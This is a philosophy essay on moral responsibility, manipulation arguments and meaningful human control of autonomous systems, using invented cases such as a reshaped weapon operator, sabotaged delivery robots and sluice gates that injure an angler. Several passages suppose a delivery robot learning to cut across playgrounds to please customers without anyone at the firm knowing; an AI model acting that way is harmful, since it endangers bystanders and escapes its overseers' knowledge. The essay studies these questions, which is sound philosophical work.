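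Fischer could answer that good news affects Plum through his understanding of it, while the button does not. But a bad smell can also change people's judgements without giving them anything to think about. Fischer could instead say that the button was crucial, since Plum would not have killed White without it. But a smell could also be crucial for someone already close to losing his temper. The main difference is that somebody pressed the button on purpose after working out the result. Pereboom stresses this calculation when he worries that readers may start to think Plum responsible. None of the three conditions for taking responsibility concerns anybody else's purposes, so Pereboom seems right that ownership, as it stands, does not distinguish the button from the smell.

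Michael McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, thinks the soft line is ill-advised and defends the hard line. In his general account of manipulation arguments, the compatibilist offers conditions as sufficient for acting freely, and the incompatibilist describes someone whom manipulators have caused to satisfy them. In Richard Taylor's 1963 version, a physiologist wires a man to an instrument and pushes buttons to produce his volitions, including the volition to pull a trigger. Taylor called this man a perfect puppet. Fischer can agree, because volitions produced this way do not respond to reasons. Plum is harder to dismiss because Pereboom made him responsive to reasons, and when Fischer appealed to ownership, Pereboom revised the story again.

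The hard line would end these revisions, but a hard-liner has to say that Plum may well be responsible in the button case. She can make this easier to accept by going through the stories in the opposite order. If the ordinary Plum seems responsible, and there is no relevant difference at any step, we have some reason to think that he is still responsible in the button case. The direction of the argument then depends on whether we are more confident in our judgment about the ordinary Plum or the manipulated one. Pereboom accepts that a compatibilist whose intuitions differ from his is not irrational, and Fischer thinks a rough draw over manipulation is good enough, given the other attractions of his view.

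Fischer and Ravizza already accepted something like the hard line for people whom others have manipulated *globally*. They allow that people can be responsible even if they were raised like the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, where planners condition members from childhood to want only what they can have. One reason to treat these people differently from Judith is that the planners did not displace any mechanism they had already made their own. But it is rather strange that one night of interference may give me an excuse when a whole childhood of it does not.

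Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can leave aside the dispute about determinism, but they need a view about people like Judith and Sally, because someone could also manipulate the people who design and supervise machines.

### The comparison with brainwashing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system whose actions do not trace to anyone's understanding to a person acting under brainwashing or indoctrination, whose behaviour is "clearly responsive to *someone's* reasons, but not to the agent's reasons". The comparison shows why the tracking condition is not enough. A delivery robot might learn to please impatient customers by cutting across playgrounds. It would be responding to the customers' reasons, but if nobody at the firm understood that it did this, nobody would be in a position to answer for it or stop it.

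The comparison fails, however, if we apply the tracing condition to a brainwashed person as though he were the system. The captors in *The Manchurian Candidate* designed their soldier's behaviour. They know what he can do and what will happen when they use him, and they presumably realise that people would blame them for it. At least one person in his design history therefore meets both requirements in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, so the soldier counts as traceable. Plum does too, since the neuroscientists understand him extremely well.

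Natalie, in De Marco and Cyr's example, would fail the tracing condition. She is just as sweet as Sally until natural forces transform her, and nobody planned or understood the change. An untraceable robot is much more like Natalie than like a brainwashed soldier.

It is reasonable, in a way, to call the soldier traceable, because his captors control him and are to blame for what they make him do. But ownership was about whether the soldier himself was responsible, and the captors' control was the reason to think he was not. The tracing condition requires only that *some* human has the right understanding, so the captors' control now counts towards meeting it.

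### Three constructed cases

The following cases are inventions for testing the two conditions, and none of them describes a real event.

*The shaped operator.* A woman approves or rejects strikes that an autonomous weapon recommends. She knows what the weapon can do and that people will blame her if she approves a bad strike. The supplier wants customers to use the weapon more, so it has designed her refresher training to make her care less about bystanders, without telling her or her superiors. She would still refuse to let the weapon fire on a school. One day she approves a strike on a lorry in a crowded square, which she would have rejected a year earlier, and several people die.

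In the sabotaged robots case, a firm tests its delivery robots carefully and protects them as well as anyone could reasonably expect. A man who has studied the robots for years secretly alters them so that they will run down a shopkeeper he hates. He understands the altered robots completely. The engineer who approved the original design does not know about the change and could not have found out.

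In the altered designer case, psychologists hired by a business rival give a car designer new values overnight, hoping he will become so ruthless that his colleagues refuse to work with him. The psychologists know nothing about cars. With his new values, the designer sees little point in protecting cyclists. He designs an automated car that brakes for them only when a collision would damage the car, and a cyclist dies. When he designed it, he knew exactly what the car would do and how people would react.

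| | Ownership condition | Tracing condition | Tracking condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped operator | Unclear. It depends on whether her reshaped judgement is the same *kind* of mechanism as before | Met by the operator, who understands the weapon and her own position. The supplier probably meets it too | Met if the reasons she now has are the relevant ones |
| Sabotaged robots | The saboteur owns the reasoning behind his plan. The engineer has not taken responsibility for acting through robots like these | Met by the saboteur, who programs the robots, understands them and knows others will blame him, unless he is not a "relevant" person | Met if his reasons are relevant, and not if the firm's or the public's are |
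| Altered designer | Not met. With crucial inputs from a manipulator, his reasoning is a kind he has not taken responsibility for | Met by the designer, who understands both the car and how others may react to him | Not met if cyclists' safety is a relevant reason |

The shaped operator is the hardest case for ownership. Nobody has interfered with her belief that her choices have effects, or with her acceptance that people can fairly blame her, and she still has good evidence for both. The evidence clause therefore does not exclude her. Her ownership depends on whether the supplier's training supplanted her judgement, as the neuroscientists supplanted Plum's, or merely influenced it, as a bad mood might. Fischer also leaves the difference between education and indoctrination unanalysed here. His and Ravizza's view of global manipulation has a further odd consequence. A veteran might have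 an excuse because the supplier replaced judgement she had already made her own, while someone the supplier had managed since childhood would have a weaker claim to one, although the supplier had done more to her.

By contrast, the manipulated woman herself readily satisfies tracing, because neither of the two requirements concerns how she came to judge strikes as she does. She also meets the further demand for endorsement, since she fully endorses the weapon.

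The word "legitimate" might help, because the definition requires the person to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them. If the operator is not a legitimate target of blame because the supplier has reshaped her values, she cannot correctly understand that she is one, so she does not meet the requirement. The same would be true of the designer. I think this reading is better than one on which any expected reaction will do, but we would need to know who is a legitimate target of blame before we could apply the condition. For manipulated people, we were supposed to use ownership to determine that.

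### Whether tracing can catch the manipulator

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably answer that tracing can continue past the operator. They trace a crash back to whoever tampered with the brakes, and an investigator who learns about the refresher training can likewise trace the strike back to the supplier, who meets the condition at least as well as the operator does. This is an advantage over a theory that looks only at the person who acted. But the condition requires *at least one* suitable person, and it gives no reason to prefer the supplier when both qualify. An inspector who checked the weapon before anyone discovered the manipulation would have found that the operator met the condition and could have ended the search there.

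The case of the altered designer is harder for this defence. The psychologists who manipulated him do not understand the car and took no part in designing or deploying it, so the car's actions do not trace to them under the definition. They are surely to blame for what they did to him, and perhaps for some of what followed, depending on what they could foresee. If the designer's new values also excuse him, there may be nobody responsible for the car's treatment of cyclists, even though the tracing condition is met. Checking the condition would not reveal this responsibility gap, because the person who satisfies it is the one with the excuse.

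The saboteur raises the opposite problem, because on a literal reading he puts the robots under meaningful human control. His bad ends do not rule this out, just as the commander's did not in her unlawful attack. He understands the robots as well as she understands her weapon, and they follow his wishes just as closely. Yet a firm that had lost control of its robots could hardly reassure the shopkeeper's family by saying that a human was in control all along.

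The definition refers to "relevant" people who design or interact with the system, and a defender could say that saboteurs are not relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not define the word for this purpose, but they provide some material for a definition when they say that whether someone can legitimately count as in control depends partly on their position in a recognised social or legal system of duties. The commander has such a position, unlike the saboteur. If only people with a recognised position count, we get the verdict we want, which is that the altered robots are not under meaningful human control because nobody at the firm understands them any longer.

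This reading is less clear if the saboteur worked for the firm and had permission to update the robots. He would then have a recognised position, and we would have to ask whether he had authority to make this particular change. Whatever his position, he is fully responsible for running down the shopkeeper. The robots would be outside meaningful human control, but we would have no doubt about whom to blame. Control in the sense that an institution recognises would then be different from responsibility, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduced control as a way of securing responsibility.

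Restricting the condition to relevant people does not help with the other two cases, because the operator still holds the position the army gave her, and the designer was hired to design cars under a contract the psychologists did not change.

A defender might therefore rely on tracking to catch what tracing misses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that whose reasons a system should track is partly a normative question. They think an automated car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, and sometimes unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. Robots that hunt a shopkeeper fail by that standard, and so does a car that ignores cyclists. An inspector could discover the car's failure by testing it on a road with bicycles, without knowing anything about its designer's past.

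The case of the operator's weapon is less clear. The weapon follows her decisions, but those decisions now give too little weight to bystanders. It therefore tracks the reasons she has today. A critic such as Veluwenkamp might prefer to count the reasons that the laws of war give her, which the weapon and its operator together do not track. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the commander's bad reasons to count in the case of the unlawful attack, so they would need to explain why the operator's do not.

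Even when tracking gives the right verdict, it does so because the system behaves badly, not because somebody manipulated a person. If the designer had always been indifferent to cyclists, without psychologists making him so, the car would be the same and would fail in the same way, but he would have no excuse. If the psychologists had instead made him unusually considerate, and he had designed a car that was very safe for everyone on the road, it would pass both tracking and tracing. Yet we might hesitate to praise him for it, much as we hesitate to blame Sally for killing George.

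Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want systems to be safe and humans to remain morally responsible for what those systems do. We cannot find out whether a car's designer is morally responsible by testing how the car behaves. An engineer who wants only safe cars and someone to contact when they go wrong might reasonably say that this does not matter, and for many purposes her standard is enough.

### Excusing one person and finding another

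Suppose an inquiry into the strike on the square discovers what the supplier did. Finding the supplier responsible would not by itself clear the operator. Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* argues that someone can be fully blameworthy for what another person freely does, if he intentionally creates the conditions for it in a way that causes it. Someone who is fully blameworthy need not be the only person to blame. For example, a man who wants his neighbour's barn to burn down might tell his hot-tempered brother about an insult and leave a can of petrol where he will find it. If the brother sets fire to the barn, we can blame both of them, and neither need be less blameworthy because the other is also to blame.

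People can also have an excuse when nobody else is to blame. Natalie seems to have as good an excuse as Sally, although no psychologists were involved. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses Xiaofei Liu's similar version of Plum's story, in which the thing that changes him is not an agent. If Natalie and Plum are not responsible, then someone can have an excuse without having been manipulated by anyone.

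Philosophers disagree about why manipulation excuses people. De Marco and Cyr distinguish *bypassing* views from *manipulator-focused* views. On a bypassing view, Sally has an excuse partly because the way she acquired her values bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and sustain them. This can happen to Natalie too. On a manipulator-focused view, being subject to another agent's will makes a significant difference to a person's responsibility, so Natalie's case is a problem for the view. Its defenders could say that she is responsible, or that she has some other excuse. Even they should not excuse everyone who has a manipulator, since Carl has one and can still be responsible for his snacks.

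Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clear the driver whose brakes someone tampered with by tracing the accident to the tampering. But his excuse is presumably that he could not stop the car and had no way of knowing this beforehand. It would be just as good if the brakes had failed because of a flaw that nobody could have detected. The excuse therefore does not depend on the tampering, although finding the person responsible for it provides useful evidence for the excuse and tells us whom to blame.

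Their example of Jim, whom a captain forces to choose one prisoner for execution, supports the same point. If Jim chooses at random in order to save the others, we would probably not blame him for the death. If he chooses a man out of spite because the man owes him money, we might well blame him, even though the captain is equally responsible for the threat in both cases.

So the inquiry still has to look at the operator, because even if the supplier is entirely guilty, she may have been able to see that there were too many people in the square. It would need to find out how much the training changed her, whether she had any chance to examine the change, and whether she could have noticed it from the way she was deciding. It might conclude that she was responsible but not blameworthy, as Fischer once said of Plum, or that she deserves less blame than someone who had always been careless about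 bystanders. These conclusions affect whether the army should discipline her and what she owes the families.

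## Systems with the same present and different pasts

It is hard to tell whether a manipulated person is excused because of her past as such or because of the manipulator's involvement. Philosophers try to separate these explanations by comparing people who are alike now but became so in different ways, including some whom nobody manipulated. The comparison also matters for machines. The staff of two control rooms may know the same things about the same system, although one group learned them over several years and the other yesterday.

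### Ann, Beth and Athena

Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* adapts a case of Mele's about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth then stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal.

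Ann and Beth are now psychologically alike in every respect that seems relevant. Structuralists hold that whether someone is responsible for an action depends only on her psychology when she acts, so if Ann is responsible for working late, Beth is too. Historicists hold that how she came to have that psychology can also matter, so Beth may have an excuse that Ann lacks. The dispute is about direct responsibility, since everyone who accepts tracing already agrees that a drunk driver's past matters.

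Harry Frankfurt is the best-known structuralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view with his example of two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. Frankfurt says that the willing addict, who is happy to be moved by this desire, acts freely, while the unwilling addict, who wishes that it did not move him, is "helplessly violated by his own desires". Frankfurt thinks it makes no difference how a person came to have a desire if he is wholeheartedly behind it and it fits reasonably well with the rest of his psychology. Fischer and Ravizza object that brainwashing could also produce this harmony. Frankfurt can accept this and still say that Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript because she now wholeheartedly wants to.

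Mele is a cautious historicist. In *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025), he argues that someone is excused for an act if four things are all true. First, the person's values had for years ruled out even wanting to do this kind of thing. Second, he was responsible for having those values. Third, manipulators suddenly reversed them, without his consent and through no fault of his, so that the act attracted him. Fourth, he either could not bring himself to do anything else or could do so only because of other values the manipulators had given him. Sally, the kind woman who woke up with a killer's values, meets these conditions if she was responsible for her kindness.

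Mele's historical condition is *negative*, because a person meets it by lacking a certain kind of past. Fischer and Ravizza's is *positive*, because it requires her to have taken responsibility. The two conditions give different results for Mele's example of Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs, desires and values. She can act immediately and can drop any value she does not want to keep. Because she has no past, she meets Mele's condition, but on Fischer and Ravizza's view she cannot be responsible for the first thing she does.

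Athena may be impossible. Donald Davidson, who invented a similar creature called Swampman, held that such a being would have no thoughts at first. Mele therefore also describes "minutelings". Technicians keep cloned human bodies unconscious for years, exercise their muscles daily, and then copy a real person's complete psychology into each one, which gives it false memories. A minuteling lives for a minute at most. If it has to make a serious moral decision in that minute and decides exactly as the original person would, Mele does not know whether it is responsible for the decision. He declines to adopt a positive condition that would imply it is not.

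He also thinks that stories about manipulation cannot on their own support a positive condition, one requiring a responsible person to have a particular kind of past. At most, they show that she must *lack* a past like Sally's. A minuteling might already believe that its choices have effects and that people can fairly blame it. Fischer and Ravizza would need to explain why these beliefs are insufficient unless it formed them partly from the results of its own past actions. They could reply that its apparent memories count as evidence because those memories seem to it just as real memories seem to us. But the evidence clause would then be about the agent's present state of mind, and their account of ownership would no longer be historical.

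Mele tests the evidence clause with Phil, the philosopher who believes that nobody is ever a fair target of praise or blame. One night surgeons secretly give Phil the opposite belief. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. His new belief does not rest on his experience, so he fails the clause. Mele doubts that many readers would conclude that Phil is not responsible for his good deed.

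### How much of the past should count

David Zimmerman makes the opposite complaint, that Fischer and Ravizza require too little of the past. In *Reasons-responsiveness and ownership-of-agency* (2002), he argues that they consider only certain formal features of how people acquire their preferences. In his view, a historicist must explain how a child who acquires values autonomously differs from one who acquires them heteronomously (roughly, as someone else's values rather than her own).

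Suppose two girls both grow up to be very honest. One girl's parents gave her reasons and let her argue back, while the other's frightened her until lying became unthinkable. Each has plenty of evidence that her choices have effects and that people can fairly blame her for them. So despite their different upbringings, they do equally well on the three conditions for taking responsibility.

Fischer answers in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* that he is not inclined to add a condition about how values are formed, because responsibility is a matter of "how we play the cards that are dealt us". This is reasonable for values, but it leaves unclear why he should care how a person came to see herself as answerable, since that view could be one more card. Fischer might say that this view is what makes her a candidate for responsibility in the first place. But Phil acts as he usually does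 on the building site, and it does not seem to matter where he got his belief that he is answerable.

Cyr rejects historicism for a different reason. Nobody chooses the character they start life with, so the first time a child is responsible for anything, she acts from a character that is entirely a matter of luck. Cyr thinks that if this luck does not rule out the child's responsibility, it cannot rule out Beth's, since Beth's new values are also a matter of luck. Mele would dispute the comparison. He imagines Mickey, a nice little boy who is just old enough to be responsible for something when manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight. It would be unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next morning. He had already learned from the results of his actions and changed his behaviour, so his old values were not entirely a matter of luck.

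Cyr holds that the past cannot by itself remove a person's responsibility, but it can affect *how* responsible she is, because someone who helped shape her own character has more control over the actions that come from it. Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann would be. Cyr compares this with how we soften towards a film villain when we learn about his childhood.

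Cyr's most useful example is a religious conversion that involves no manipulator. A despicable man converts, finds that he has new values, and does a good deed because of them. Cyr thinks the man deserves some credit, but much less than someone who had worked to become good. He says historicists cannot agree because they would have to treat the convert like a victim of manipulation and give him no credit. This seems too strong. Mele's four-part condition applies only when manipulators are involved, so it does not rule out credit for the convert. Fischer and Ravizza could say that he still uses the ordinary practical reasoning he made his own as a child. But neither condition explains why he should get *less* credit, as many people would say he should.

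Michael McKenna defended the structuralist side for years while remaining officially agnostic, but in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016) he constructs a historical theory. This is some indication of how evenly balanced the dispute is.

### When somebody has to understand the system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires somebody to understand the system, but they do not specify *when*. They could mean that somebody understood the system at some time, or that somebody understands it when it acts. The condition sounds historical because "tracing" suggests following something back in time. They also say that the person who understands the system may belong to its "design history or use context", and a design history can include people who left long ago.

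The drunk driver's case favours the first reading, since what matters there is what she understood before she drove. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a person can be in control without being "contiguous in space and time" with what the system does. A commander who understands a weapon and launches it should still be held responsible even if she is asleep or drunk by the time it reaches its target.

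The second reading fits better with their claim that tracing should help to prevent harm, because someone who understood the system before she retired may be unable to do anything about it now. The demand that one person meet both requirements "at the same time" rules out dividing the knowledge and the responsibility between two people, but it doesn't settle which reading is right, since one person could have had both ten years ago.

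Neither reading makes the condition historicist, since neither depends on how anyone came to understand the system. If Athena appeared in the control room already holding the right beliefs, she would meet the condition on both readings.

### A system that changes hands

The two readings give different answers when people leave and systems change. In an invented case, a water company uses an automated system to open the sluice gates on a river. Marta, who designed it, knows that the gates open when the water reaches a certain height. By then it has usually been raining for hours, and nobody is in the river. She has tested the gates for two years, and she accepts that people could fairly blame her if the gates hurt someone.

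Marta then moves to Lisbon, and nobody at the company takes over her knowledge of the system. Six months later, the company installs an update that lets the gates open as soon as the forecast predicts heavy rain in the hills. The programmers who wrote it know nothing about this particular river, and the technician who installs it follows a checklist. In the spring a new operator, Owen, takes over the system and Marta's manual for the old version. One sunny afternoon in May, the gates open even though the river hasn't risen, and the water knocks over an angler, who breaks his leg.

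The last column of the table applies a requirement modelled on ownership. Someone in charge must have come to see, from their own evidence, what their decisions about this kind of system lead to and that people can fairly blame them for the results. For simplicity, the table counts only people who actually understand the system, not those who are in a position to understand it but don't.

| Date | Event | Somebody understood it at some time | Somebody understands it when it acts | Ownership-style requirement |
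|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | The gates start work under Marta | Met | Met | Met by Marta |
| 30 June 2025 | Marta leaves | Met by Marta | Met by Marta, unless the person must be able to intervene | Not met by anyone in charge |
| 12 January 2026 | The company installs the update | Met only if this is still the same system | Not met | Not met |
| 1 April 2026 | Owen takes over with the old manual | Met only if this is still the same system | Not met | Not met |
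| 9 May 2026 | The gates open in sunshine and injure the angler | Met only if this is still the same system | Not met | Not met |
| 1 September 2026 | Owen has studied the update and watched the gates for months | Met | Met | Met by Owen |

The day after Marta leaves, she still understands the gates as well as anyone ever has. If the second reading requires only understanding, the system remains under control even though the only person who understands it is in Lisbon and has handed in her pass. To get the result that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven presumably want, we have to add the requirement that the person can still do something about the system.

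The update raises a different question, whether Marta ever understood *this* system. The gates, the river and the name on the control panel are the same, but she has never heard of the forecasts. Her understanding of how the gates worked the year before clearly did not put them under meaningful human control in May. So the first reading must at least require that somebody understood the system as it is when it acts. We have no general rule for deciding when a changed system is still the same system, just as we have none for deciding when two pieces of reasoning belong to the same kind of mechanism. A new reason for opening the gates would probably make it a different system for this purpose, but a new colour for the control screen would not.

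Even with this correction, the two readings can lead to different conclusions. Suppose Marta had written the update herself and left the next morning without telling anyone. Somebody would then have understood the system that injured the angler, and we could blame her for not leaving a note. The first reading therefore helps us decide whom to blame. But nobody at the company would have known that the gates could open on a sunny day, so her understanding would not have protected the angler.

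Owen is hard to blame. He read the manual, he had good reason to trust it, and he accepted the job knowing he would have to answer for the gates. If the notes on the update were in a folder he could have opened, he was perhaps in a position to understand the system. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording, this may be enough to satisfy the tracing condition. But he had no reason to look for the notes. We would probably rather blame the manager who ordered the update and did not have the manual rewritten.

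On the ownership-style requirement, Owen has taken responsibility for gates that open when the river rises, but the company has given him gates of a different kind. Vincent, writing about Fischer and Ravizza's condition, discusses *implanted* mechanisms. The system Owen inherits is a little like one, since other people built it, changed it and gave it to him. He can make it his own by working with it, as he has by September, but not by signing a handover form.

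However, if someone had given Owen the correct notes on 1 April, he could have understood the gates by lunchtime, which would have satisfied both readings of the tracing condition. The ownership-style requirement might have taken longer to meet, because he would have had almost no experience of the gates or of answering for them.

### Two teams that know the same things

Suppose two companies on the same river use identical gates. The upstream team has run its gates for six years, has seen them stick in frost and open in sunshine, and has had to explain itself to the anglers' club more than once. The downstream team learned everything it knows yesterday from a consultant who had never seen the gates. The team believed him even though it knew that his last two reports were invented. By luck, everything he said was true, including whom people would blame. If an inspector questioned both teams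 today, they would give her the same answers.

By Nozick's test for knowledge, the downstream team doesn't know how its gates work, because it would have believed the consultant whatever he said. But the team could go and watch the gates, so it is surely "in the position to understand" them, which is enough for the tracing condition.

An evidence clause would exclude the downstream team for as long as its beliefs depended on the consultant. This includes the team's beliefs about itself. The upstream team thinks people can fairly blame it because it has had to answer for what its gates did and has learned which excuses the anglers accept, while the downstream team thinks so because the consultant told it so. The clause also has a practical advantage, because people whose beliefs rest on good evidence tend to change them when the evidence changes. The upstream team would probably notice if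 an update made its gates behave oddly, but the downstream team might keep trusting the briefing, or believe a later one that was wrong.

A structuralist can grant all of this and still deny that the past matters. How readily people notice problems and change their minds are facts about what they are like now. If the downstream team is more gullible, the teams differ in the present, and we can object to that gullibility without mentioning yesterday's briefing. To test whether history matters, we have to make the downstream team just as alert, as sceptical and as ready to answer for its gates as the other team. The people in the river would then be equally safe with either team, and it is hard to say what we would have lost by leaving out the evidence clause, except a preference for people who learned things in the approved way.

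The structuralist doesn't have to give up ownership either. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, proposes that a person owns a mental state or mechanism if it belongs to, or partly rests on, a coherent set of psychological states. His example is Larry, who asks a stage hypnotist to cure his fear of clowns. The hypnotist secretly gives him the desire to rob a bank instead, along with the desire to have that desire. Larry robs the bank the next day. Matheson agrees with historicists that Larry is not responsible, but his reason is that the robbery makes no sense given what else is true of Larry's psychology now. On this view, the downstream team's beliefs about the gates could be its own after a single day, if they fit with how its members plan their shifts, what they worry about and how they treat the anglers.

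This reply seems right about safety, as long as we can tell what people are like now. But an inspector can't easily see whether a team would notice a problem it has never met. It helps her to ask how the team learned about its gates, because six years of frost and complaints are good evidence that it would notice, and a briefing from a known fabricator is not. A structuralist can accept this, since the inspector is using the past only to learn about the present.

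The reply is less convincing about blame. Suppose both teams, now equally alert, ignore the same warning, and somebody is hurt at each set of gates. If Cyr is right, we should blame the upstream team more, because its members have had six years to shape how they respond to warnings, while the others have had a day. The tracing condition treats the two teams alike, because it requires only that somebody suitable is responsible and does not measure how responsible they are.

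## Ways to keep or restore ownership

Nobody decided to open the sluice gates when they opened in sunshine. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition is about the agent whose mechanism produces an action, so before giving it up for machines, one might look for an agent who could meet it. Candidates include the machine itself, the company that runs it, which is still there after people like Marta leave, and a person who deliberately takes the machine on, much as one takes on a dog.

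### Whether a machine could own its mechanism

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can sense its surroundings, learn from experience and act without an operator. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) point out that philosophers usually mean something more demanding, such as the capacity to choose one's goals or to reflect on one's desires and change them. Sluice gates plainly lack such capacities, but a much more advanced robot might have them.

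Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible tend to name something robots lack, such as emotions or the ability to suffer when punished. Roboticists can reply that they will build the missing feature into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by assuming the roboticists succeed. They imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, and adopts the values it thinks reasons best support. They argue that even this robot may not be responsible, because of how it came to have these capacities.

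They rely on Mele's historical view of autonomy and his case of Beth, whom brainwashers made as devoted to her work as Ann is. They think an engineered robot is closer to Beth than to Ann. One difference is that Beth lost values she had spent years forming, while the robot had no earlier values to lose. But Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values. The devil does not bypass the agent's control over its own mind, because the agent had no such control before. Mele still counts these values as compelled if the agent cannot get rid of them and did not arrange to have them.

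For Hakli and Mäkelä, every robot is in this position. Without an objective, a robot will do nothing, not even learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, designers write a function that scores outcomes, and the robot learns to act in ways that raise its score. What it learns may surprise them, but its learning always serves a goal they chose and it apparently cannot drop. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly all his values and ends up a peace activist. They wonder whether we can even imagine a robot changing in this way.

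The obvious objection is that nobody chooses their starting point. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that what matters is the kind of determination, not whether outside factors determine us at all. This answer is harder to defend because they also say that compulsion need not come from an agent. We did not choose to dislike pain or to want company, we cannot give these attitudes up, and a child without any such attitudes would not learn much. The mercenary presumably turned to peace because of a sympathy for others that he never chose to have. Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why a permanent goal from an engineer is worse than one from evolution.

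Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, objects that they have answered only the people who think determinism rules out responsibility. Frankfurt and Fischer reject that view, and both hold that a designed agent can be responsible. One case on which they disagree with Gudmunsen is Mele's story of Ernie, in which a nearly omniscient being called Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom so that the man who grows from it will do a particular thing thirty years later. Fischer thinks Ernie can be responsible for doing it because nobody displaced a mechanism he already owned. The same is true of the version of Professor Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth.

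If Fischer is right, a robot's engineered history does not prevent it from owning its mechanism on his and Ravizza's theory. The robot would still have to learn from its own experience, as the girl with the blocks did, that its choices have effects and that people can fairly blame it. Engineers could not install the belief about blame, for the same reason Jerry could not make Frank responsible by giving him such a belief. A robot that had spent years among people who thanked it and complained about it might acquire the belief properly.

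It would be hard to know whether it had. McKenna's behavioural test for Phil would be too easy to pass. A delivery robot can already apologise for being late, which gives us very little reason to think that it sees itself as anything. We can assume that the right sort of belief usually lies behind a person's apology, but not behind one from a machine whose makers wanted it to be polite.

Gudmunsen doesn't accept Fischer's verdict on Ernie and looks for a condition that separates designed agents from ordinary people. The condition uses an idea from the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who call the cause most reliably connected with an action its *causal source*. If you decide to go home and go, the source is normally your decision, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. If a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper.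 Gudmunsen proposes that an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of what it does is *another agent's* action.

On this proposal, our taste for sugar does not make us less autonomous, because it comes from evolution, which is not an agent. Gudmunsen thinks the choices of designers, who are agents, are the causal source of most of what their machines do. So, according to the thesis, every artificial system that existed in 2023 lacked autonomy, including systems that learn.

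The proposal has an awkward result for people whom nobody manipulated. If Beth had acquired Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field, she would meet Gudmunsen's condition. Gudmunsen accepts this and compares her to someone born into bad moral luck. But Natalie, the sweet woman whom natural forces made murderous, seemed to have as good an excuse as Sally, whom psychologists had changed.

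The verdict on learning machines is also less certain than it looks. Gudmunsen treats designers as the source because they would have adjusted the design to get the same result in different conditions, as someone designing a golf ball for the moon would make it heavier. This is true of results the designers wanted. But if a delivery robot learns to cut across playgrounds without anyone at the firm knowing, nobody would have adjusted the design to preserve that habit. The impatient customers who rewarded it may have contributed more to the habit than the designers did.

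Gudmunsen's preferred way to build an autonomous machine is to let artificial organisms evolve, so that selection explains what they do better than any designer's choices could. In Gudmunsen's view, designing a machine to be autonomous is not enough, because the designer still chooses its senses, its body and the way it thinks. Nor is it enough to draw the machine's desires at random from a list, because somebody has to write the list.

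This project aims to give humanity a non-human point of view to compare with its own. It would be close to self-defeating as a way of closing responsibility gaps. On Gudmunsen's condition, the less the designers' choices explain what a machine does, the stronger the machine's claim to its actions and the harder it is to trace those actions to a designer. We might get a machine that owned its mechanism, but only by giving up much of the human control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were trying to secure.

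### Companies and hybrid agents

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) asks whether the fact that we blame companies, which are also artificial, gives us a reason to blame machines. People create both for a purpose, and both have procedures for deciding how to achieve it. A company can weigh its options in committee and define harms in its policies. If this makes a company responsible, a suitably built machine seems to qualify as well. Courtenage argues that a lack of consciousness doesn't rule the machine out, because we boycott companies that dump sewage in rivers without supposing that they are conscious.

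Courtenage thinks the difference lies in manipulation, and he distinguishes limiting what a person can do from controlling what she wants. Suppose someone secretly arranges things so that a woman can choose only among different ways of hurting her neighbour. She may still be responsible for the one she picks, if she freely wants to hurt him. But she isn't responsible if someone has altered her mind so that she cannot conceive of doing anything else. Courtenage thinks design affects a machine in this second way. For example, a face-recognition system that picks candidates for promotion gets both its goal and its standards from its design.

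Adding randomness would not free the machine, because relying on chance would be part of the design too. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's coin tosser differs because she *chose* to use the coin.) Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not free it either, because it would judge each change by the standards it started with. Courtenage allows one possible exception. A robot instructed only to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how to do this, might have a design so weak that the robot counts as free. He does not say how weak the design would have to be.

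A company also has a design, set out in its founding documents and policies, but it consists of people whose wills are not part of that design. If the directors of the water company come to care about the river, they can change the company's policies because of their own values. Courtenage concludes that a company is only ever partly manipulated, so it has no excuse. Unlike a company, a machine is not made up of the people who use and administer it.

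Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from almost the same fact. In their view, members create a group for their own purposes, give it its central values and its way of making decisions, and carry out everything it does. They therefore think that holding the group responsible in its own right is unfair, and that ultimate responsibility lies with the members. Robots differ from groups because a robot can act without anyone's continuous control.

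One might reply that a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three directors vote separately on whether new gates are safe and whether the company can afford them. The first director says yes to both. The second thinks the gates are safe but too expensive, and the third thinks they are affordable but unsafe. Each question gets two yes votes, so the company buys the gates, although two directors would have voted against buying them. Hakli and Mäkelä can accept this, because the members wanted a procedure that would sometimes go against them, and they can control the group by setting one up.

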